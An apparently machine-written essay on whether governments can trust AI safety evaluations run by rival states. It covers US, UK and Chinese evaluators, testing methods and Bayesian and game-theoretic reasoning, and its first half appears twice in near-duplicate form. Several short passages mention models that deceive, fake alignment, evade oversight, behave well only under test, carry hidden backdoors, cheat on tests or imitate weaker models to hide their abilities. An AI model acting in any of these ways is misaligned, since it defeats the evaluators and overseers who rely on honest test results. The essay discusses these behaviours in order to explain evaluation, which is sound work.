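# Credibility of AI safety test results produced by a rival state's evaluators

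## Who tests advanced AI for governments, and how a test result is made

Governments test advanced AI models to learn whether they could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a chemical or biological weapon. A safety test, or evaluation, is a structured trial of what a model can do, tends to do or refuses to do. The evaluator is the body that runs the trial and reports the result, and a state evaluator either belongs to a government or takes direction from one. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first state evaluators around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Other countries followed, and China presented its own in February 2025.

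The same governments compete over AI, so each has reason to doubt what the others report. "Rival" here describes a relation between two states, so an American evaluator is a rival's evaluator to the Chinese government, and vice versa.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model from its own country poses no serious cyber risk, and the report reaches a rival government whose companies already want to use the model. Officials there can accept the finding, repeat the test, ask for the underlying data, or ignore the report. Accepting a false reassurance would leave their networks exposed, while dismissing an honest report would tie up scarce testers on a harmless model. A report that a model is dangerous also needs checking, since a false alarm can keep a competitor's product off the market. To choose sensibly, the officials need to know what the evaluator measured and how.

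### Ability, safeguards and tendencies

"Safe" can mean at least three things in a test report, and evidence for one of them is poor evidence for the others.

Tests of ability measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it perform. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment, reports that the American and British evaluators test for biological and cyber abilities that could serve an attacker. If a model breaks into a practice network during a test, it can break into networks of that kind. A failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because a more skilled tester might have got more out of the same model. Evaluators can therefore show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is not.

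Safeguards are the measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, or that block such requests before they reach it. To test them, the evaluator acts as an attacker and looks for a wording or a trick that gets through. A successful attack reveals a weakness, but a failed search may only mean that the tester ran out of time or ideas. The result also depends on where the model runs. A company can filter what passes through its own service, but if it releases open weights (the model's numerical parameters, free for anyone to download), users can run the model without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing. A foreign government can then learn very little about the copies on other people's machines from a good safeguards score for the company's service.

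The third kind of test measures what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Singer and colleagues cite reports by the developers Anthropic and OpenAI of models that deceived people to reach an objective, feigned agreement with human values, or evaded oversight mechanisms. To measure how often this happens, an evaluator builds a scenario with an opportunity to misbehave, runs it many times and counts the cases of misbehaviour. It is hard to infer from that count how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, makes the inference harder because a model may behave well only under test. A deliberate backdoor is even harder to find. If a developer has trained a model to misbehave only when it meets a secret trigger, an evaluator who doesn't have the trigger can run thousands of trials without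 detecting the backdoor.

Governments also differ over what belongs in a safety test. Singer and colleagues found that some Chinese evaluators check whether a model could advise users on making dangerous chemicals, much as foreign evaluators do, and also check for outputs that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image. A single overall "safety score" could combine both kinds of result, and a foreign reader would need the breakdown to use the score.

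### From a model to a published number

In a hypothetical example, a state evaluator tests an unreleased model on forty hacking tasks and reports that the model solved twelve.

Evaluators first decide which version of a model to test. Developers produce many versions under one name, including early and late training snapshots, versions with and without safeguards, and updates after release. If a version refuses hacking requests, a test of its hacking ability will mostly measure the refusals. Outsiders normally see only a product name and perhaps a date, so they cannot confirm that the tested model is the one the public later received. Open weights remove most of this doubt. For example, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released with open weights in June 2026, and anyone with the hardware could obtain the same model.

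The evaluator next needs access to the model, and the level of access varies. At the most basic level, it sends questions through the same interface as a paying customer. With deeper access, it may switch off the filters, read the model's intermediate reasoning or work directly with the weights. Time also matters, because a tester with two days will find less than one with a month. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a briefing on the two countries' AI bureaucracies, explains that a US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before release. Evaluators call this pre-deployment access. Outsiders usually learn that an arrangement exists, but seldom learn its terms or what the developer held back.

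The evaluator then needs a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. It can publish the benchmark or hold it out, meaning keep it private so that developers cannot train a model on the answers. Secrecy protects the test but also prevents outsiders from judging how hard or relevant the tasks were. The June order takes secrecy further than most. According to Asia Society, the cyber benchmark it sets up is classified because the thresholds could reveal US capabilities in cyber operations. A foreign government could at most learn that a model had crossed a threshold, without knowing what the threshold was.

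Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, probably leaves the most room for two honest evaluators to disagree. It covers the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the computing budget and the number of attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. When *p* is 5%, that chance is about 40% with ten attempts and about 92% with fifty. An evaluator who allowed one attempt could therefore find the model harmless while another who allowed fifty found it alarming, even if neither reported false data. Published reports often give the number of attempts, but less often the full prompts and tool settings, which an outsider needs to repeat the test.

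Scoring is sometimes mechanical, as when a test checks whether the model retrieved a hidden file from a target computer. But a model can also reach the right answer in the wrong way, such as by finding a published solution online, and the evaluator has to decide whether that counts. The problem is common enough that CAISI's research blog has a post on cheating in tests of AI agents. When the task is open-ended, such as writing a laboratory protocol, a human expert or a second AI model has to grade the answer, and graders do not always agree. Evaluators give outsiders the total scores but mostly keep the transcripts, which would let outsiders check how the model earned each point.

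The evaluators now have to turn our twelve out of forty into a finding. Even if the tasks are a fair sample of the kind of hacking that matters, forty is a small number, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 18% to 45%. Then they have to say what 30% means, including whether it is more than last year's models managed or a competent human could manage in the same time, and whether it warrants the words "serious risk". The scores alone don't settle these questions, so two evaluators with identical score sheets could write different summaries. This stage depends most on judgement, and it is also the one outsiders see best, because evaluators write the summary for readers.

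Finally, someone decides whether to publish the result, and that person may well be outside the evaluator. Asia Society notes that administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its model evaluations while the government implemented the new order. However, the centre's website lists the assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released only on 16 June, so the pause began after that assessment, ended, or did not cover it. A foreign reader cannot tell which. When an evaluator publishes nothing about a model, the reader also cannot tell whether it found nothing, found something too sensitive to publish, or never ran the test.

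### The evaluators and their powers

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name follows the Trump administration's preferred term for AI, but NIST's news items still use "CAISI".

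NIST says its AI testing centre works through voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The centre assesses American systems and those of "adversary" countries, and its duties include ensuring US dominance of international standards. It cannot license a model or stop a release. According to Asia Society, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let the centre test their models, and it has more model-testing expertise than any other part of the US government.

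Much American testing happens outside CAISI. National security agencies lead the classified cyber benchmarking under the June order, in coordination with CAISI. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has assessed Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk in a Top Secret setting since April 2024. The US government may therefore have several results for the same model, and a rival will normally see only the unclassified one. If CAISI published a mild finding about an American model, Chinese officials could reasonably wonder what the classified tests had found.

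The British evaluator, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also started as a new organisation inside government, without statutory power over developers. According to Singer and colleagues, it does similar work to its American counterpart, testing models from companies in the UK for dangerous abilities and studying "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

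The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a network of existing Chinese institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its founders launched it alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented it abroad as China's version of an AI safety institute. Singer and colleagues concluded in June 2025 that its main job was to represent China in international talks, and that it did not appear to be set up to test frontier models, the most advanced ones. They found its leaders' claim of government support credible, but the exact relationship unclear.

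Some members of CnAISDA do the testing in China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry, runs safety tests, as do the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy. Singer and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that the quality and nature of this work was sometimes unclear. Their remark describes what outsiders could see, which may differ from how good the tests were. For a foreign government, the legal status of a result matters as much as its technical quality. Although CAICT is a ministry's research arm, the Chinese state does not necessarily stand behind its results as it would behind a declaration by its foreign ministry.

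According to Asia Society's briefing, written after the June 2026 order, Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". Several ministries, the security services and the military have a stake, but none is clearly in charge of evaluation. There is little sign that this had changed by late November. China's public statements on AI talks with the United States that autumn named no such body. On 8 October, a reporter asked when the two sides would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. A foreign ministry spokesperson suggested asking the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026), a brief Chinese news item that does not identify the department. Beijing may have assigned the role without announcing it.

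The briefing describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where the people who know how to test models are not the people who can commit their government. CAISI is its main American example. I think this description is more useful than contrasting an American evaluator with a missing Chinese one, because it identifies what a rival would want from either side: a result from competent testers that the state is prepared to take responsibility for.

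## Who tests advanced AI for governments, and how a test result is made

Governments test advanced AI models to learn whether they could help someone cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into computer networks or making a chemical or biological weapon. A safety test, or evaluation, is a structured trial of what a model can do, tends to do or refuses to do. The evaluator is the body that runs the trial and reports the result. A state evaluator belongs to a government or takes direction from one. The United Kingdom and the United States founded the first state evaluators around the time of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Other countries followed, and China presented its counterpart in February 2025.

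The same governments compete over AI, so each has reason to doubt what the others report. "Rival" here describes a relation between two states, so an American evaluator is a rival's evaluator to Chinese officials, and vice versa.

Suppose an evaluator reports that a new model from its own country poses no serious cyber risk, and companies in a rival country already want to use the model. Officials in the rival country can accept the finding, repeat the test, ask for the underlying data, or ignore the report. Accepting a false reassurance would leave their networks exposed, while dismissing an honest report would tie up scarce testers on a harmless model. Officials face the same choice when a report says a model is dangerous, but in that case a false alarm could keep a competitor's product off the market. To choose well, they need to know what the evaluator measured and how.

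### Ability, safeguards and tendencies

"Safe" can mean several things in a test report, and evidence for one of them is poor evidence for the others.

Tests of ability measure what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it perform. The American and British evaluators test for biological and cyber abilities that could help an attacker, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, a Carnegie Endowment study (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). Evaluators can show that a model is dangerous more easily than they can show that it is not. A model that breaks into a practice network can break into networks of that kind, but one that fails might have done better with a more skilled tester.

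Safeguards are measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, or that block such requests before they reach it. An evaluator tests them by acting as an attacker and looking for wording or tricks that get through. Finding none may only mean that the evaluator ran out of time or ideas. The result also depends on where the model runs. A company can filter what passes through its own service, but if it releases open weights (the model's numerical parameters, free for anyone to download), users can run the model without the filter and retrain it to stop refusing. In that case, a foreign government can learn very little about the copies on other people's machines from a good safeguards score for the company's service.

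Tests of tendencies measure what a model does when nobody has asked it for anything harmful. Singer and colleagues cite reports by developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, of models that deceived people to reach an objective, feigned agreement with human values, or got round the mechanisms meant to oversee them. To measure how often this happens, an evaluator builds a scenario with an opportunity to misbehave, runs it many times and counts the cases of misbehaviour. The count applies to that scenario, and it is hard to tell from it how the model would behave in ordinary use. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, adds to the difficulty because the model may behave well only then. A deliberate backdoor is even harder to find. If a developer has trained a model to misbehave only when it meets a secret trigger, an evaluator without the trigger can run thousands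 of trials and see no misbehaviour.

Governments also differ over what a safety test should cover. Singer and colleagues found that some Chinese evaluators check whether a model could advise users on making dangerous chemicals, much as foreign evaluators do, and also check for outputs that the Chinese government considers harmful to the national image. A single "safety score" could combine the two, so a foreign reader would need the breakdown to use it.

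### From a model to a published number

In a hypothetical example, a state evaluator tests an unreleased model on forty hacking tasks and reports that the model solved twelve.

Evaluators must first decide which version of a model to test. Developers produce many versions under one name, including early and late snapshots from training, versions with and without safeguards, and updates after release. If a version refuses hacking requests, a test of its hacking ability will mostly measure the refusals. Outsiders normally see only a product name and perhaps a date, so they cannot establish that the tested model is the one the public later received. Open weights remove most of this doubt, because anyone with the hardware can obtain the same model and try it. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, has assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.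 NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's web page, lists the assessment among its news items.

The evaluator then needs access to the model. With limited access, it sends questions through the same interface as a paying customer. With deeper access, it may switch off the filters, read the model's intermediate reasoning or work directly with the weights. A tester with two days will also find less than one with a month. A US executive order of June 2026 encourages developers to give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before release, according to *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an Asia Society briefing on the two countries' AI bureaucracies. Evaluators call this pre-deployment access. Outsiders usually learn that an arrangement exists, but seldom learn its terms or what the developer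 held back.

The evaluator then needs tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and an evaluator can publish it or hold it out, meaning keep it private so that developers cannot train a model on the answers. Keeping it private protects the test but also prevents anyone else from judging whether the forty tasks were hard, easy or relevant. The June order goes further than most. According to Asia Society, its cyber benchmark is classified out of concern that the thresholds could reveal sensitive information about cyber operations. A foreign government could at most learn that a model had crossed a threshold, without knowing what the threshold was.

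Elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full ability, probably leaves the most room for two honest evaluators to disagree. It covers the wording of the prompts, the tools the model may use, the computing budget and the number of attempts. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For a task it solves one time in twenty, that is 5% with one attempt, about 40% with ten and about 92% with fifty. So the same model could look harmless to an evaluator who allowed one attempt and alarming to one who allowed fifty, even if neither reported false data. Published reports often give the number of attempts, but less often include the full prompts and tool settings, which an outsider would also need to repeat the test.

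Some scoring is mechanical, such as checking whether the model retrieved a hidden file from the target computer. But a model can also reach the right answer in the wrong way, for example by finding a published solution online, and the evaluator has to decide whether that counts. CAISI's research blog has a post on cheating in tests of AI agents. A human expert or a second AI model has to grade open-ended tasks, such as writing a laboratory protocol, and graders do not always agree. Outsiders get the total scores, but evaluators keep most of the transcripts that would let them check how the model earned each point.

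Evaluators then have to interpret the score of twelve out of forty. Even if the tasks are a fair sample of the kind of hacking that matters, forty is a small number, and a standard 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 18% to 45%. Evaluators also have to judge whether 30% is more than last year's models managed, or more than a competent human could do in the same time, and whether it warrants the words "serious risk". Two evaluators with identical score sheets could write different summaries. The summary is also the part of the process most visible to outsiders, since it is written for them.

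The last step is deciding whether to publish, and someone outside the evaluator may make that decision. Asia Society notes that administration officials reportedly told CAISI in June 2026 to pause publication of its model evaluations while the government implemented the new order. But CAISI lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai did not release until 16 June, so the pause either began after the assessment was published, had already ended, or did not cover it. When an evaluator publishes nothing about a model, a foreign reader cannot tell whether it found nothing, found something too sensitive to publish, or never ran the test.

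### The evaluators and their powers

CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in 2026 was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The abbreviation CAISI is still used, including in NIST's news items.

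According to NIST, the centre works with developers by voluntary agreement and leads unclassified tests, focusing on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It assesses AI systems from the US and "adversary" countries, and also works to ensure US dominance of international standards. It cannot license a model or stop a release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to let it test their models, according to Asia Society, which says the centre has more model-testing expertise than any other part of the US government.

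Much American testing happens outside CAISI. National security agencies lead the classified cyber benchmarking under the June order, in coordination with CAISI. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, has worked with the national laboratories since April 2024 to assess Anthropic's models for nuclear and radiological risk in a Top Secret setting. "The US government's result" can therefore mean any of several results, and a rival will normally read only the unclassified one. If CAISI published a mild finding about an American model, Chinese officials could reasonably wonder what the classified tests had found.

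The British evaluator, now the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), also started as a new organisation inside government, without statutory power over developers. Singer and colleagues describe its work as similar to that of its American counterpart. They say it tests British companies' models for dangerous abilities and studies "safety cases", which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause catastrophic harm.

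China instead has a network of existing institutions, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which includes Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its founders launched it alongside the Paris AI summit in February 2025 and presented it abroad as China's version of an AI safety institute. In June 2025, Singer and colleagues at Carnegie concluded that its main job was to represent China in international talks, and that it did not appear to have the structure for testing frontier models, the most advanced ones. Its leaders say they have the government's support, a claim the researchers found credible, though they found the exact relationship unclear.

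In China, some of CnAISDA's members run safety tests, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research academy under the industry ministry. Singer and colleagues wrote in mid-2025 that the quality and nature of this work was sometimes unclear. Their remark concerns what outsiders could see, which may differ from how good the tests were. For a foreign government, the legal status of a result matters as much as its technical quality. A CAICT result comes from a ministry's research arm, but the Chinese state does not necessarily stand behind it as it would a declaration by its foreign ministry.

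Asia Society wrote after the June 2026 order that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". Several ministries, the security services and the military all have a stake, but none is clearly in charge of evaluation. There is little sign that this had changed by late November. Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (2026), a short Chinese news item, reports that on 8 October a reporter asked a foreign ministry spokesperson when the new AI dialogue with the United States would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson suggested asking the responsible department, without naming it. Beijing may have assigned the evaluator's role without announcing it.

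Asia Society sees an "expertise-authority gap" in both China and the United States, where the people who know how to test models cannot commit their government, and the officials who can commit it lack the skill to test. CAISI is its main American example. This description is more useful than contrasting an American evaluator with the lack of a Chinese one, because a rival would want either side's results to come from competent testers and to have a government willing to stand behind them.

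### The 2026 dialogue between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China first held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Diplomats and White House staff ran them without the technical agencies, and Asia Society considers this the main reason the talks did not continue after the US administration changed. Presidents Trump and Xi revived the idea at their Beijing summit in May 2026. In September, officials discussed AI during a round of trade negotiations in the United States, and China's commerce ministry counted this as the first dialogue under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

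Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the two sides agreed on a standing AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and on a communication channel for AI-related incidents. The Chinese announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), uses the term "artificial intelligence". Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the two leaders had agreed on the new term. The two governments would have to take some care over a joint test report, since they worded even a short joint commitment so differently.

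The incident channel is for warnings about things that have already gone wrong, which are a different kind of evidence from test results. Its rules were still undecided in the autumn. The Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, citing someone close to the Chinese negotiators in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, expected the November round to discuss which incidents to report, how fast to report them, and a shared grading of AI risks. The grading matters for testing because a score of 30% has no common meaning until both sides agree on what counts as a major risk.

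US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the United States and China expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would cover testing methods, but it would not oblige either government to share its test results or believe the other's.

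It remains unconfirmed whether the November session took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and according to the Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. The readout does not mention testing or a dialogue session. Bessent, back in Washington, pointed to an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which mentions no outcome on model testing. Five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri still described the dialogue as scheduled for November in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026). Abiri argued that incident alerts help only after something has gone wrong, and that the two governments should next discuss what developers must do before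 releasing a powerful system. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

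## How far a rival's report should change a government's estimate of risk

A report from a source with a stake in the outcome can still be good evidence. Its strength depends on how much more likely the source is to issue the report if its claims are true than if they are false. Bias changes that comparison, and officials who can roughly quantify the bias can work out how much the report should change their estimate of risk.

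Suppose countries A and B are rivals. A company in B has built a model, and officials in A think there is a 30% chance that it is dangerous. B's state evaluator tests the model and either reports that it is safe or raises an alarm. An honest test raises an alarm for 90% of dangerous models and 5% of safe ones. These figures are illustrative.

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, is simplest in odds. The odds of danger are the chance that the model is dangerous divided by the chance that it is safe, so 30% becomes 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The rule is then:

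odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this report if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of getting it if the model is safe. For an honest alarm, the ratio is 0.90/0.05, or 18, which raises the probability of danger from 30% to 88.5%. For an honest report of "safe", the ratio is 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105, which lowers the probability from 30% to 4.3%.

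A government's estimate of risk after a rival's report depends heavily on its estimate beforehand. Officials who began with a 60% estimate of danger would still put it at 14% after the same honest report of "safe". Two governments can therefore disagree about a model even if both trust the evaluator completely.

### Hidden alarms

B's evaluator might also hide a share *c* of the alarms about its own country's models and report "safe" instead, perhaps because its government wants to sell those models abroad. A dangerous model can then get a "safe" report either because the test misses the danger or because the evaluator hides it. The likelihood ratio of a "safe" report becomes (0.10 + 0.90*c*)/(0.95 + 0.05*c*). If the evaluator hides half its alarms, the ratio is about 0.56 and the chance of danger is 19.5%. If it hides all of them, it reports "safe" whatever it finds, so the ratio is 1 and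 the officials' estimate stays at the original 30%.

Even fairly modest hiding of alarms can make a "safe" report too unreliable to act on. If A admits foreign models only when the chance of danger is below 10%, a "safe" report from B justifies admission only if A's officials believe the evaluator hides fewer than about one alarm in six.

Officials will not know *c*, but for a single report they can use their average estimate of it. If they think the evaluator is equally likely to be honest or to hide every alarm, the result is 19.5%, the same as for an evaluator that certainly hides half. Over several reports, they should update those odds using the evaluator's record. An honest evaluator would report "safe" for about 70% of models like this one, so it would produce five "safe" reports in a row about 16% of the time. An evaluator that hides every alarm would always do so. After five such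 reports, the officials' confidence that the evaluator is honest should drop from 50% to about 14%. One published alarm would rule out an evaluator that hides them all, but a government that understood this could publish an alarm about a minor model to win trust for its reports on important ones.

### Admissions against interest

A's officials should give an alarm that B's evaluator publishes about B's models as much weight as they would if B hid none. Hiding reduces alarms about dangerous and safe models by the same proportion, *c*, so (1 − *c*) cancels out of the likelihood ratio, 0.90(1 − *c*)/[0.05(1 − *c*)]. The ratio is still 18 for any *c* below 1, and A's officials should still raise their estimate of the risk to 88.5%.

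Myers (1998) argues in *When biased advice is a good thing* that, in foreign policy, an unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser can warn a leader of a policy's harmful consequences in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. Courts also give special weight to statements that damage the speaker, but only to the damaging parts. In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), a man caught with cocaine in his car admitted that he was transporting it but said that it belonged to someone else. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the admission did not make the rest of his story more credible, and noted that mixing falsehood with truth is an effective way to lie. Similarly, if B's evaluator writes that a model is good at hacking but that its safeguards hold, A's officials have reason to believe the first claim and should discount the second as they would any other reassurance.

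The ratio of 18 also depends on assumptions that could be wrong. One is that the evaluator hides true and false alarms at the same rate. If it hid half of the true ones, because those were the most embarrassing, and published all the false ones, the ratio would fall to 9. Another is that the evaluator never invents alarms about its own country's models, though it might do so to advertise them. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) recounts how Anthropic disclosed in April 2026 that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. OpenAI's chief executive called the presentation "fear-based marketing". But Anthropic also restricted access to the model, which is a greater sacrifice than a boast requires. A's officials could likewise check whether anyone in B gave something up because of an alarm from B's evaluator.

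### Invented alarms

The opposite bias appears when B's evaluator tests a model from A. Suppose it raises an alarm about every model that fails and invents alarms about half of those that pass. An alarm then appears for 95% of dangerous models and 52.5% of safe ones, so the likelihood ratio of an alarm is about 1.8. If officials in a third country again start at a 30% chance of danger, an alarm should raise their estimate only to about 44%.

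An honest alarm is strong evidence because safe models rarely trigger one, so even a few invented alarms weaken it considerably. If the evaluator invented alarms about only one in ten of the models that passed its tests, the ratio would drop from 18 to about 6. A "safe" report about a rival's model would keep its full value, for the same reason that an admission does.

| What the evaluator does | Chance of danger after "safe" | Chance of danger after an alarm |
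|---|---|---|
| Reports honestly | 4.3% | 88.5% |
| Hides half of its alarms | 19.5% | 88.5% |
| Hides all of its alarms | 30% | No alarm appears |
| Invents alarms about half the models that pass | 4.3% | 44% |

Officials therefore need to know which way the evaluator is biased about the model in question. A single score for the evaluator's general trustworthiness would not be enough. The calculation is the same whether B is China or the United States.

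### Reports that nobody can check

So far *c* has been fixed, but a government can choose how much to hide, and it will consider how readers will respond. Economists call a message "cheap talk" when the sender gives up nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. If B's government wants A to believe "safe" in every case, it has no reason to report any alarm. A's officials can work this out, so they ignore the report.

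A report conveys some information when the two sides' interests partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows something that a receiver needs for a decision affecting them both. In the model, the sender reports only which broad range the truth falls in, and can convey more information when the two sides' preferences are closer.

Suppose government A receives a report from rival state B, whose evaluator grades danger from 0 to 1. Every value is equally likely at first. A wants restrictions equal to the true value, B wants them 0.1 lower, and each side minds an error equally in either direction. B would understate exact figures if A believed them, so A cannot take them at face value. But A can still rely on two broad grades, "below 0.7" and "above 0.7", and would respond with restrictions of 0.35 to the first and 0.85 to the second.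 When the true value is 0.7, B wants 0.6, which is halfway between those responses, so either grade suits it equally well. Below 0.7 it prefers the response to the lower grade, and above 0.7 the response to the higher one, so it has no reason to misreport. A could not rely on a scale with more grades, and if B wanted restrictions 0.25 lower, A could not rely on even these two.

*Cheap Talk*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, describes two extremes. Full honesty is possible when the two sides' interests coincide, and talk conveys nothing useful when one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. Rival governments are somewhere in between, depending on the danger. Both would suffer from an engineered pandemic, so B has a reason to tell A about a model that could help start one. If a model is instead good at breaking into A's networks, B's intelligence services may prefer that A not know.

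### What silence means

A's position improves if B's evaluator can withhold results but cannot lie about them. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains why using the example of a seller with a box of apples. The box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows the number and may not lie about it. If the seller labels the box "at least six", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Economists call this unravelling. Sellers with the fullest boxes disclose their counts, which gives sellers with the next fullest a reason to disclose theirs, and so on until only sellers with empty boxes have no reason to disclose.

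Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts but not misstate them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. In the running example, A's officials would treat silence about a tested model as an alarm and set their risk estimate at 88.5%, so B would gain nothing by withholding the result.

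The argument depends on conditions that rival governments often cannot meet. The first is that readers can check the report's claims. They often can if the model is open-weight, but if it is unreleased they may have only the evaluator's word. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes verifiable disclosure and cheap talk as the two ends of a continuum, and a state's test report can contain claims from several points along it.

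The second condition is that readers know whether the evaluator has a result to report. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, and Milgrom notes that his buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". A foreign government usually cannot tell whether anyone tested an unreported model. If B's evaluator tests half of B's models and publishes only the passes, the likelihood ratio of silence is about 1.8, which raises the estimated chance of danger from 30% to only 44%. If the evaluator tests one model in ten, silence raises the estimate to only 32%. B could restore much of the pressure on itself to disclose results by announcing in advance which models it will test.

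An evaluator that reports each result honestly can still choose which results to report. In a variant of Milgrom's model, the buyer can absorb only a few of the salesman's facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. An evaluator that condenses hundreds of scores into a two-page summary can do the same. The buyer can guard against this by assuming that each missing fact is no better than the worst one reported.

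Readers may not be suspicious enough when a rival withholds results. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which senders with private information could disclose it to receivers or stay silent. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not sceptical enough about the silence unless they got repeated feedback. Governments rarely get quick feedback on an AI model that nobody reported on, so officials could easily make the same mistake.

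### Why danger is easier to prove than safety

B's evaluator can sometimes prove that its warning is right, even to officials in A who distrust it. If a model broke into a practice network, the evaluator can share the tasks, prompts and settings so that A's officials can repeat the test, provided they have access to the model. Once they have watched the model succeed, B's motives no longer matter. A working attack alone would not be enough, because a human expert could have produced it.

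Evaluators cannot demonstrate that a model is unable to do something. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that tests set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have drawn out its full ability. They cite OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of one class of software flaws in a standard test. With better tools, it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

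A may be unable to tell whether B's evaluator tested poorly or lied. Suppose the evaluator is honest, but its test catches only 60% of dangerous models instead of the 90% first assumed. After a "safe" report, the chance of danger is about 15%. It is also about 15% if the test does catch 90% but the evaluator hides a third of its alarms.

Repeating the test helps little if both tests make the same mistakes. A second honest pass would cut the chance of danger from 4.3% to about 0.5% if the tests' mistakes were independent. If both missed the same models because nobody yet knew how to draw out the ability, the chance would stay between 4% and 5%. Developers can also fine-tune a model to imitate the results of a weaker one, as shown in work by van der Weij and colleagues cited in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026). A's officials could run such a model on their own computers, get the same score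 B reported, and still be wrong about what it can do.

Researchers on both sides of the rivalry accept this limit. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, whose contributors include staff of CAICT, UK AISI and several American developers, concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful ability. It adds that the worst behaviour found in a test is typically only a lower bound on the harm a model could do. A government that demands proof of harmlessness from its rival is therefore asking for something its own evaluator could not supply either.

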